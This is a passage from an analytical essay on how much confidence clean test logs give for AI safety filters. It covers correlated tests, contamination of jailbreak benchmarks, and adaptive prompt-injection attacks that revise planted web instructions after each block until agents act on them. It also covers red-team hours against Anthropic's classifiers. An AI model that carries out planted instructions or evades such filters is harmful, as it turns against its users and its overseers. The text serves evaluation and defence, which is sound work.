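If $\lambda = p$, one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and the expression reduces to $(1-p)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, all the tests share one outcome, and the chance of a clean run is $1-p$ however many tests there are. A control with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 would then have a chance of just under 99.99% of passing even ten million tests.

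### When more passes lower confidence

An assessor can seldom be sure whether tests are independent. Salako and Zhao allow for this doubt in their calculations and find that, as passes accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises to a peak but then falls towards zero.

The chat operator's figures show how. Keep $\theta = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $b = 0.001$, and let $\varphi = 0.05$ be the operator's prior probability that the tests tend to share outcomes. Using the worst case from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper by Salako and Zhao, the least confidence in the claim is

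$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + \varphi(1-b) + (1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n}.$$

This is 87% after 1,000 passes and peaks at about 91% after about 3,300. It then falls to 85% by 10,000 and 44% by 30,000.

The cause is the middle term in the denominator, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. It represents a filter that is slightly too unreliable but whose tests all share one outcome, so a clean log of any length is almost certain. By contrast, a good filter that misses one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests. A long enough clean log is therefore less likely with a good filter than with a mediocre one whose tests are uninformative, and the mediocre filter eventually becomes the more probable explanation, even if it was thought unlikely at first.

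Engineers think this way in practice. If a filter has never failed in 30,000 attempts, someone should ask whether the test program is sending real attacks and whether the grader can recognise a failure. Salako and Zhao give similar reasons for their doubt: the test cases may be unusually easy, the program that generates them may leave out the inputs that make the software fail, or the check on the results may be faulty.

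The formula assumes a very pessimistic prior, and the filter could be far better than its engineering goal. The result is therefore a lower bound on the operator's confidence, and an operator who can justify more detailed beliefs may be entitled to more. But more detail about the failure probability alone does not stop confidence from falling. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, the assessors have complete, continuous priors for $p$ and assign a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated. Their guaranteed confidence follows the ordinary Bayesian figure closely at first, and for longer if they were confident to begin with, but it still falls to zero eventually.

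Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on a system's failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% bound on its failure probability is 0.0047%. A prior doubt of 0.35% about independence raises that bound to 10%.

A longer run of passes never lowers confidence that a system has no faults, because a fault-free system passes every test. If the operator's 80% were confidence that the filter is perfect, the guaranteed confidence would rise with every pass and level off at about 94%. It would never reach 100%, because a flawed filter whose tests all pass or all fail together could produce the same clean log as a perfect one.

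A reactor protection system can be simple enough for perfection to be a serious possibility. Salako and Zhao don't extend that possibility to driverless cars, because the cars rely on machine learning to do a complicated job. A filter that must recognise harmful requests in any wording or language looks more like those cars, so its operator can't justify an 80% probability that it is perfect, or probably even 1%.

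A few misses can increase confidence in the control. If a log has 29,998 passes and two separate misses, the tests did not all share one outcome, and the grader can detect at least some failures. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty as passes accumulate, although each miss greatly increases the testing required. Confidence can also stay at zero if the assessor strongly suspected from the start that the test outcomes were dependent. The remedy for an overlong clean log is another kind of evidence, such as a check that the grader detects planted failures.

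### The limits of testing for very high reliability

When a single failure could kill many people, the required failure probability may be so low that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 1993 using the example of civil aircraft, where regulators asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical systems. A limit this low makes sense because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from one system over 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems.

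Suppose software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the assessor started with no useful beliefs about it. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first complete a billion in testing, which would take one machine more than 100,000 years. The same expression works for demands. After 3,000 passes, the chat operator has an even chance of another 3,000 and a 13% chance of a year without failures at 20,000 demands a year.

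Strong prior beliefs would close the gap, but then nearly all the confidence would come from those beliefs and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, and who is prepared to test it for a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. They also consider other sources of confidence, including a good record with earlier products, mathematical proof and backup versions written by separate teams, and conclude that each helps but that even together they fall well short.

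Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the limit either. In data from one command-and-control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. Any repair may also introduce a new fault.

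Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the argument's basic message still valid after twenty years, even though some requirements had become stricter. For example, the protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, a hundred times lower than the figure for Sizewell B. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the reliability of machine-learning components, describes proof by mileage alone as infeasible for rare catastrophic events in driverless cars.

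Littlewood and Strigini never set a numerical limit, although other writers have credited them with one. The claim an assessor can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also noticed that computers had become fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of tests, so the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to the test equipment and the program that judges the results.

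The operator of an AI safety filter may be able to afford three million automated test prompts, and on paper a run without misses would support a claim of at most one miss in a million. To justify that claim, the operator would need three million harmful requests that differ in ways that matter and resemble what users send, plus a reliable way to grade the results. Few operators have these. If the prompts came from a thousand templates, and all rewordings of a template had the same outcome, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.3%, no matter how much the operator spent on computing.

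### Extending use as evidence accumulates

Operators can't wait for proof of near-perfect reliability before they release anything, so many roll out gradually. They start with a few users, watch for trouble and expand if none appears. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turned this practice into a method in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, again with driverless cars as the example. The method aims to keep the risk acceptable at each stage and uses safe operation in one stage as evidence for a larger next stage.

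An early version of the work, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), accepts that nobody can show a car to be as safe as a good human driver before the car is in extensive use. An assessor may still be able to show something easier, that an accident is unlikely in the early phases, when few cars are on the road. The method therefore computes a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period, which Bishop and colleagues call the "confidence horizon", according to Salako and Muhammad.

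The chat operator could use it as follows. The prior belief is again 80% confidence that the filter misses no more than one demand in 10,000, and the operator wants at least a 75% chance that the next stage of use passes without a miss. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad derive the worst-case probability of a clean run of future demands after a clean run of past ones. With independent demands, their result gives these horizons:

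| Demands handled so far, all passes | Further demands with at least a 75% chance of no miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 650 |
| 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 3,000 | about 2,400 |
| 10,000 | about 2,700 |

The first thousand passes triple the horizon. After that it grows slowly, and it can never exceed about 2,900 demands, because the operator's stated belief allows for a filter that misses exactly one demand in 10,000. To extend it past that limit, the operator needs evidence for a stricter engineering goal or has to accept a lower chance of a stage without failures.

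Each forecast covers only the next stage, so a series of safe stages is less certain than any one of them. If three stages each have a 75% chance of passing without a miss, the chance that all three do could be as low as 42% if the stages were independent. The estimate of the risk to people exposed during the first stage rests almost entirely on the prior belief, since there is no operating record yet. If the operator's 80% was too optimistic, those users will be the first exposed to a higher risk than estimated.

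The method also depends on someone noticing failures. Unlike a crash, a filter's miss is easy to overlook, so the operator can count a live demand towards the next stage only after checking what happened to it. If reviewers audit 500 harmful requests, including any that the filter let through, and find no misses, the operator can enter 500 passes in the calculation, however many blocks the log contains.

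## How the choice of test cases affects a pass log

The chat operator's bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean tests applies only to requests like those tested. If those requests were easy to block, a poor filter would have produced the same log.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give a worse result if the claim were false. Mayo calls a claim that meets both conditions severely tested. A clean log meets the first condition for the claim that a filter is robust, but whether it meets the second depends on the test cases. For Mayo, sincerely trying to find faults is not enough, because a sincere tester can still choose a test that would miss them.

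The 3/n bound follows the same reasoning. The 3,000 passes severely test the claim that the failure probability is below 0.1%, but barely test the claim that it is below 0.01%. Even the 0.1% claim is severely tested only if the operator drew the tests at random from the demands it covers.

A likelihood ratio shows how much the choice of cases should affect an assessor's confidence. It compares the probability of a clean log from a robust control with the probability of one from a weak control:

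$$\frac{P(\text{robust}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{robust})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{robust})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{weak})}.$$

Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that a control is robust, and a robust control always passes the whole suite. If a weak control would also pass it 95% of the time, a full pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and raises the assessor's confidence to 51%. If a weak control would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 20 and confidence rises to 95%. With this harder suite, an assessor who started at 10% would reach 69%.

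The operator can roughly estimate how likely a weak control is to pass the suite by testing one that is known to be weak, such as a simple list of banned words. If the list also blocks all 3,000 attacks, the filter's clean log is almost no evidence that the filter is robust.

Mayo objects to using likelihood ratios as the measure of evidence, partly because the two hypotheses may leave out other possibilities. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it barely tests the 90% figure. Comparing "robust" with "weak" can have the same problem, because filters can be weak in different ways. Suppose 90% of weak filters have a fault that the suite would expose 95% of the time, and the other 10% have a fault in an area that the suite never touches. A weak filter then has a 14.5% chance of passing. After a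 pass, an assessor who started out 50% confident that the filter was robust should be 87% confident, instead of the 95% that would be justified if every weak filter had the first kind of fault. Adding more cases of the same kind would not raise that confidence above 91%.

### Selection that makes a control look better

Mayo calls choices of data or hypotheses "biasing selection effects" when they make a test less severe, or make its severity impossible to assess. She compares them to a marksman who draws a circle around a cluster of bullet holes and takes the cluster as proof of good aim. Such choices reduce the test's ability to find errors without making the claim itself less believable, so an assessor can't correct for them just by starting with a lower opinion of the filter.

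The people who design a control often write its tests, and they tend to test what they thought of. If nobody on the chat operator's team considered requests in Welsh, the filter's training data and the test suite will probably both lack them. The 3,000 passes would then be no evidence of how the filter handles Welsh, however carefully the team worked.

Public attacks cause a different problem, because developers may already have trained on them. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used attack detector, got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, but JailbreakBench contains plainly worded requests, which a detector trained to recognise manipulative wording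 might miss even if it had memorised nothing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten openly available filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young acknowledges that this drop doesn't prove contamination, meaning that the filter was trained on the public prompts. The new prompts were also harder, because they put harmful requests in a plausible professional setting.

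The mix of prompts also differed. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all the new ones were harmful, so a filter that let almost everything through would be less accurate on the new set even if it had never been trained on the public one. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the published totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. The change in mix does not fully explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

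Repairing failures is good engineering, but it makes later passes on the same cases easier to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who adds every known jailbreak to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours. Suppose the chat filter at first missed 60 of its 3,000 scripted attacks, or 2%. The operator retrains it on those 60, reruns the suite and gets 3,000 passes. If the filter has learned only those 60 wordings, its failure probability on new attacks of the same kind is still about 2%, twenty times the 0.1% bound that the clean log appears to support. The filter may have learned something more general, but the operator needs new cases to find out.

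An operator can also get a clean log by choosing when to stop and what to report. A filter with a 3% chance of missing each attack has about a 5% chance of blocking every attack in a batch of 100. If the operator runs 20 batches and reports only the best one, there is a 62% chance that the reported batch is clean. The full record would contain about 60 misses in 2,000 tests.

Hiding misses is misleading on any theory of evidence. If an operator reports every result but stops testing when the record looks good, statisticians disagree about whether the reason for stopping matters. Under the likelihood principle, the results contain all the evidence, so the reason is irrelevant. Mayo rejects this principle, arguing that a tester who is free to continue until the result looks right is more likely to reach a false conclusion, and that an assessor should take this into account.

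Live logs have a selection effect that the operator doesn't control, because their contents depend on who chose to attack. Google searched an archive of the public web for text planted in pages to manipulate AI systems that read them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. The malicious examples were mostly simple, and the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025 did not appear in significant numbers. A filter that blocked all of this text would have a long pass log, but it would not have been tested against a skilled attacker.

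Google searched for known patterns and left out most social media, so it may have missed better-hidden attacks. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, so a pass log from the earlier months may already underrepresent the attacks a filter faces.

### Selection that makes a control look worse

Testers looking for weaknesses pick difficult cases, so the failure rate on a hard suite, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, can be much higher than the rate in ordinary use and is not an estimate of it. If the chat filter misses 20% of a hard suite, and cases like those make up one in 200 live requests, they add 0.1 percentage points to the live failure probability. To estimate the live rate, the operator also needs to know how often the filter fails on the other 199.

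Test cases can also be hard because the right answer is debatable. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Young's test counts allowing this question as an error, but plenty of honest users might ask it.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark controls for the difficulty of requests by pairing each plain request with jailbreak versions of it and using the same generation settings and grader for both. A model's "resilience gap" is its share of safe responses to the plain requests minus its share under attack. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across the eight models.

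The gap between plainly worded requests and attacks varied widely by type of harm. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses 1.56% of the time, the lowest rate of any category, but the rate rose to 16.67% under attack. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% for plain requests to 17.67% under attack.

None of these percentages estimates a live failure rate, because Maple and colleagues selected both the requests and the attacks by their results. They tried about 12,000 public practice prompts on twelve models, kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, and then favoured those that most models had handled safely. From the top 75 in each hazard category, two reviewers chose 24 that were clear, short and easy to rewrite. A request that every model refused could not enter the benchmark, so the baseline rate of 11.08% partly reflects the selection rule. For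 the attacks, the team tried various settings on three models and kept the most successful settings.

The average unsafe-response rate ranged from 12.0% for the least effective category of attack to 35.7% for the most effective, so a benchmark with a different mix of attacks would have produced a different overall result.

Grading adds uncertainty that is hard to quantify. On human-labelled responses, the automated grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. An assessor can't use these published error rates to correct the results, because the rates can't hold across the whole benchmark. A grader with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, but the reported unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%.

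MLCommons publishes an overall grade and resilience gap for each model. It also publishes results by hazard and by attack category, averaged over all the models. It does not disclose the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code that produces them, or the grader's component models and instructions. Publishing these could help attackers and let developers tune their models to the test without making them more robust. Authorised auditors can examine the full evidence. MLCommons also withholds each model's results by hazard because it can't yet attach adequate margins of error to them.

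The plain requests are not secret because they come from a public set. A developer who trained a model on that set could lower its baseline rate, and if the training did not carry over to the rewritten versions, the model's resilience gap would grow.

### What each remedy repairs

Held-out cases are ones the developer never sees, so the control can't have learned them directly. Holding cases out solves few other problems, according to Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) in *Benchmark Contamination*. A model may have trained on the documents used to write the test, on the outcome a question asks it to predict, or on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern. A model with access to files or the web may also find the answers during the test.

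Angulo and colleagues mainly discuss tests of ability, but familiar patterns are also a problem when testing filters. If the chat operator writes a private suite by rewording published jailbreaks, a filter trained on the originals may pass it easily and still miss an unfamiliar type of attack. For such cases, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing changes before the test that shouldn't affect the answer, such as new names or irrelevant details, and reporting the scores with and without them. A large difference suggests that the system depends on familiar patterns.

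Once the operator has used failures on held-out cases to repair the filter, those cases are training data, and the operator needs new ones for the next estimate.

Random sampling from a stated population corrects an unrepresentative mix, and it is the only one of these remedies that justifies applying the 3/n bound to live use. It takes a lot of work when harmful requests are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the operator has to check about three million messages to find 3,000 harmful requests, because a sample selected by the filter would leave out the ones it missed. The operator can reduce this work by testing common and unusual harmful requests separately and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of harmful requests in live use. Even a perfect sample describes only the period it came from, and it will include few skilled attackers if few were using the service then.

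Independent test authors are less likely to share the designers' blind spots. They can still share blind spots with each other if they all work from the same published attacks, and they may be less skilled than the people who will attack the service. Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore requires the red team to be more competent, on average, than the novice attackers it represents, and to have enough resources and motivation. It also requires a representative set of harmful requests, which threat experts draw up separately, so the red team is free to choose its methods but does not decide which harms count.

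A pre-registered stopping rule specifies before testing how many cases the operator will run and which results count. It fixes the 20-batch problem if the operator also commits to publishing all results. The rule may allow early stopping, as long as the error calculation accounts for it. But it doesn't make the cases any harder. If an operator pre-registers 3,000 easy attacks, the log will accurately show only how the control handled easy attacks.

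Pre-registration can also expose weaknesses in the evaluation itself. Angulo and colleagues registered the method and thresholds for an audit of 41 documents, mostly to find out how fully the documents reported their evaluations. Only 13% gave the elicitation budget, meaning how much effort the testers had put into drawing out the behaviour. That figure is rough because the two people coding the documents often disagreed. Their median agreement score was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

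### Why operators keep fixed suites

A fixed suite is good for detecting regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work, but poor for estimating a live failure rate. Suppose the chat filter misses about 2% of a large collection of attacks. If the operator draws one sample of 3,000 before an update and a new one after it, the number of misses could differ by 20 through chance alone. If the operator uses the same 3,000 both times, with settings that make the responses repeatable, 20 extra misses mean that the filter or the grader has changed. The cases don't have to be representative or secret for this purpose.

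Fixed cases also make comparisons possible. The average resilience gap for text models was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed between versions. If MLCommons had also run the old suite on the new models with the old grader, it could have separated changes in the models from changes in the test.

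A fixed suite detects fewer weaknesses as developers train the filter on it, since the filter can keep blocking the same 3,000 attacks while getting worse at blocking others. Fixed attacks also can't show what an attacker would try after seeing the filter's response. An operator can keep the old suite for checking updates and use a second, regularly replaced set to estimate the failure probability, as long as the log keeps the two sets of passes separate.

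## What blocked attempts show about attackers who adapt

The chat operator's 3,000 scripted attacks were all fixed attacks, written in advance and not changed in response to the filter. A real attacker can try something else after a block, and can use the block as a clue about what to try.

### Why the next attempt is not a random draw

Persistence alone can defeat a control that rarely fails. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

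$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

The operator's clean log put the upper bound on the filter's failure probability at 0.1%. If the true probability is that high, a patient user would probably get past the filter within 1,000 messages.

This calculation treats every attempt as a random draw from the same population, but attackers remember what failed. Suppose the filter misses exactly one of 1,000 equally common kinds of request. An attacker who picks kinds at random and forgets the results needs 1,000 attempts on average. One who never repeats a failed kind needs about 500 on average, and is certain to succeed by the thousandth. If each block allowed an attacker to rule out half of the remaining kinds, about ten attempts would be enough. Few real blocks reveal that much, but any information reduces the number of attempts needed.

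In a log of blocks, the first eight or nine entries look the same for all three attackers. The operator would count nine passes for the filter just as the fastest attacker was about to get through. That attacker can then reuse the kind of request that worked, so the filter's failure probability becomes 100% against this person but is still 0.1% over the old population.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than independent ones would, because some targets are harder than others. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for another person. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, under automated adaptive attacks in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one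 attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because the attacks kept failing in some cases, however often the attacker tried.

If each case has its own fixed chance of success, the easy cases succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the overall success rate can't rise faster than the equal-chance formula predicts. If it does rise faster, the later attempts must have been better than the first.

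### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences in an October 2025 study, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although most were originally reported to have rates near zero. Results from 2026 evaluations are more mixed.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. It measured an attack's success rate as the share of attacked cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, this average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

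But the two figures for Qwen3-4B come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset", because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. If those 40 were easier to attack, as the name suggests, the fixed attacks would have done better on them too, and adaptation accounts for less than the full 20 points. With only 40 cases, a 50% success rate also has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

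He and colleagues also built a defence of their own, which held the average success rate of six adaptive attacks to 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. Adaptive attacks therefore don't always succeed, though the same team chose both the defence and the attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks with fixed and then adaptive injections, which makes its comparison cleaner. The fixed injections, collected mostly from live websites, succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the agent. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

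Chen and colleagues then put a detector in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages containing the original injections. An assessor who saw only that figure might expect the agent to be fairly safe.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks attacked successfully, no detector | With detector | With detector, if every attempt had the first one's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
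| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 10% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 59% |

With 64 attempts, the detector reduced the success rate by only about nine points. The last column shows the success rates that the equal-chance formula predicts from the first-attempt rate. The actual rates are far higher, so the later attempts were better than the original ones. Some of that improvement may not have come from learning from blocks. Leading language models wrote the revisions, while the originals came mostly from the web, and the same models might have written better attacks without any feedback.

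Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 used pages that the detector let through. The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

A user might not notice these attacks. Of the successful attacks on the guarded agent, 194 changed something in its working environment, and in 182 of those the agent also finished the user's task. A log that recorded a pass for every finished task would have listed all 182 as passes.

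Narisetty and colleagues found no such rise when they tested Progent, a defence that checks each action the agent proposes against a set of permissions instead of trying to recognise malicious text. An ordinary program does the checking, although a language model writes and updates the permissions. The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to get past Progent succeeded in 2.6%.

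Narisetty and colleagues conclude that Progent withstood this test. They say the result is consistent with a fixed check on actions being harder to beat than a detector, but they don't claim to have established this. They used one weak model, one design of adaptive attack and eight user tasks from each of three applications. They also suspect that the changes aimed at Progent made the attack less persuasive to the agent. If so, the 2.6% figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. A more heavily optimised attack, or one that used only permitted actions, might still succeed. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

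The attack in this test was also less adaptive than the one in *BrowseSafe++*. The team wrote it with knowledge of Progent, but appears to have run it as a single template without revising it after each failure. The averages also conceal differences between applications. Attack success rose from 1.9% to 3.7% in the banking application but fell from 10.8% to 4.2% in the messaging application. In the third application, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so those cases provide little evidence about the defence. The results hardly changed over three runs, which shows that the test is repeatable, but does not show that the eight tasks tested per application represent the rest.

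Progent also made the agent less useful. The agent completed 45.2% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it.

### Effort as the measure

A block rate is a poor measure of protection when the attacker can try again. The *BrowseSafe++* detector stopped about 19 in 20 of the original attacks, but it raised the average number of attempts per task by only about 75%, from 9.73 to 16.98. (Both averages count a task as 64 attempts if the attacker never succeeded.) That is a modest increase for someone with an automated attack program.

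Effort can also be measured in money, as in FAR.AI's price estimates, or in hours of skilled work. Anthropic has published several records in hours for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The figures are easy to run together, but they cover different systems:

| System | Model behind it | Estimated effort | What counted as a universal jailbreak | Found |
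|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,720 hours | one attack, all ten questions answered in at least half an unguarded model's detail | none |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,700 hours | one attack, detailed answers to all eight questions | one |
| 2026 successor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 hours | one attack, all eight questions answered in at least half an unguarded model's detail | none |

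Anthropic usually describes the prototype's record as "over 3,000 hours". The table gives the mean estimate from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which is based on usage logs and participants' own reports and has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Participants extracted some harmful information. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best attempt got answers to six of the ten questions.

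One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. An error in the surrounding software had let participants receive a little more text after the filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the infrastructure and left the report out of the count. That is reasonable for a claim about the filter. For a claim about the whole service, the count should be one, because an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

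The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built an updated version that refused far fewer. In an automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 generated attacks succeeded against the updated version, compared with 86% against the model alone. Anthropic doesn't say outright which version it used in the public demonstration that followed, but it was probably the updated one, since both the demonstration and that version dealt with chemical weapons.

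Nobody cleared all eight levels of the demonstration in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used an attack that Anthropic considered borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used attacks that did not qualify as universal. A log of the week would therefore contain one failure if it counted only universal jailbreaks, but four if it counted everyone who got all eight answers.

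The successor's record also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability (more than five of the eight questions answered), which took 30 hours to find. In the abstract, they say only that no attack drew answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an undefended model's. This claim is weaker than the table's, because an attack whose answers were 60% as detailed as the undefended model's would be consistent with the abstract but would count as universal under the paper's threshold.

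### What hours without a success can support

The 3/n rule has an equivalent for time. Suppose testers discover successful attacks at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-rT}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$r \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

With 4,720 hours of testing, the prototype's bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. With 3,242 hours, the low end of the estimated effort, it is one per 1,080. The successor's bound, based on 1,736 hours, is one per 580. It is weaker because testers spent less time on the successor, so the bounds alone can't show which system is better.

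Five people working 40 hours a week for five weeks would spend 1,000 hours. If the rate of finding universal jailbreaks against the successor were at its upper bound, they would have an 82% chance of finding at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,736 hours without a success are not enough to show that.

Counting less severe failures weakens the bound further. One high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours gives an upper bound on the discovery rate of about one per 370 hours.

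The difference between the prototype's clean record and the demonstration's single universal jailbreak could also be due to chance. If the prototype's true discovery rate had matched the demonstration's observed rate of one per 3,700 hours, its testers would still have had about a 28% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours.

The same caution applies to improvements between versions. The successor had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, while an implementation of the previous design had 13 in 695,000. Cunningham and colleagues correctly describe the successor's rate as the lowest of the four systems they tested. But at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The successor is probably better, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how much better it is.

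### Whether the discovery rate is constant

The 3/T bound treats every hour of testing as equally likely to produce a jailbreak. The demonstration gives some reason to doubt this. If its 3,700 hours were spread evenly over the week, the first five days contained about 2,640 hours without a full pass. Applying the bound at that point would have given an expected maximum of 1.2 full passes in the remaining two days. At that rate, four passes would have had only about a 3% chance.

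The hours may not have been spread evenly, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If two thirds of the work took place in the last two days, four passes would be unsurprising. Participants also had to clear the levels in order, so nobody could have finished in the first few minutes. Either way, an operator who stopped after five days would have seen no passes in the log and underestimated how close people were to getting through.

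In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker's success rate per attempt first rose and then fell. The first attempt against the guarded agent succeeded on 1.37% of tasks. Over the first eight attempts, each attempt had on average about an 11% chance of breaking a task that was still unbroken. That chance fell to about 3% over the next eight attempts and 1.4% over the remaining 48, as the easier tasks dropped out. The rate at any one stage would have poorly predicted the rate at the next.

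Adding up many people's hours also hides how long each person had to learn. The prototype's 183 active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, and the demonstration's 339 spent about 11. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the implementation of the previous design reported taking 27 hours on average, and one person took 100 hours on another version. If finding a jailbreak usually takes someone 30 hours of building on earlier failures, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours may find nothing, while 26 people may find several by spending roughly the same total, or 183 hours each. Some of the prototype's testers surely worked much longer than the average, but the total doesn't show how many.

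The amount of testing done in an hour also varies. The successor's testers made about 114 attempts per hour, or one every half minute, which suggests that some of them used scripts. A later attacker with better tools could make more attempts, or better ones, in an hour.

The discovery rate also covers only the search for a first success. Once someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, the next person needs only minutes to use it, so the hours of searching in the operator's record no longer apply to that attack.

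### Whether the testers resemble attackers

Anthropic's experience shows that the participants in a bounty programme don't represent every attacker. Outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version of the filter, while the programme's participants found none that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many hours the experts worked, so an assessor can't calculate their discovery rate. More hours from the same bounty participants would have tightened the 3/T bound, but it still wouldn't have accounted for attackers with more skill or better tools.

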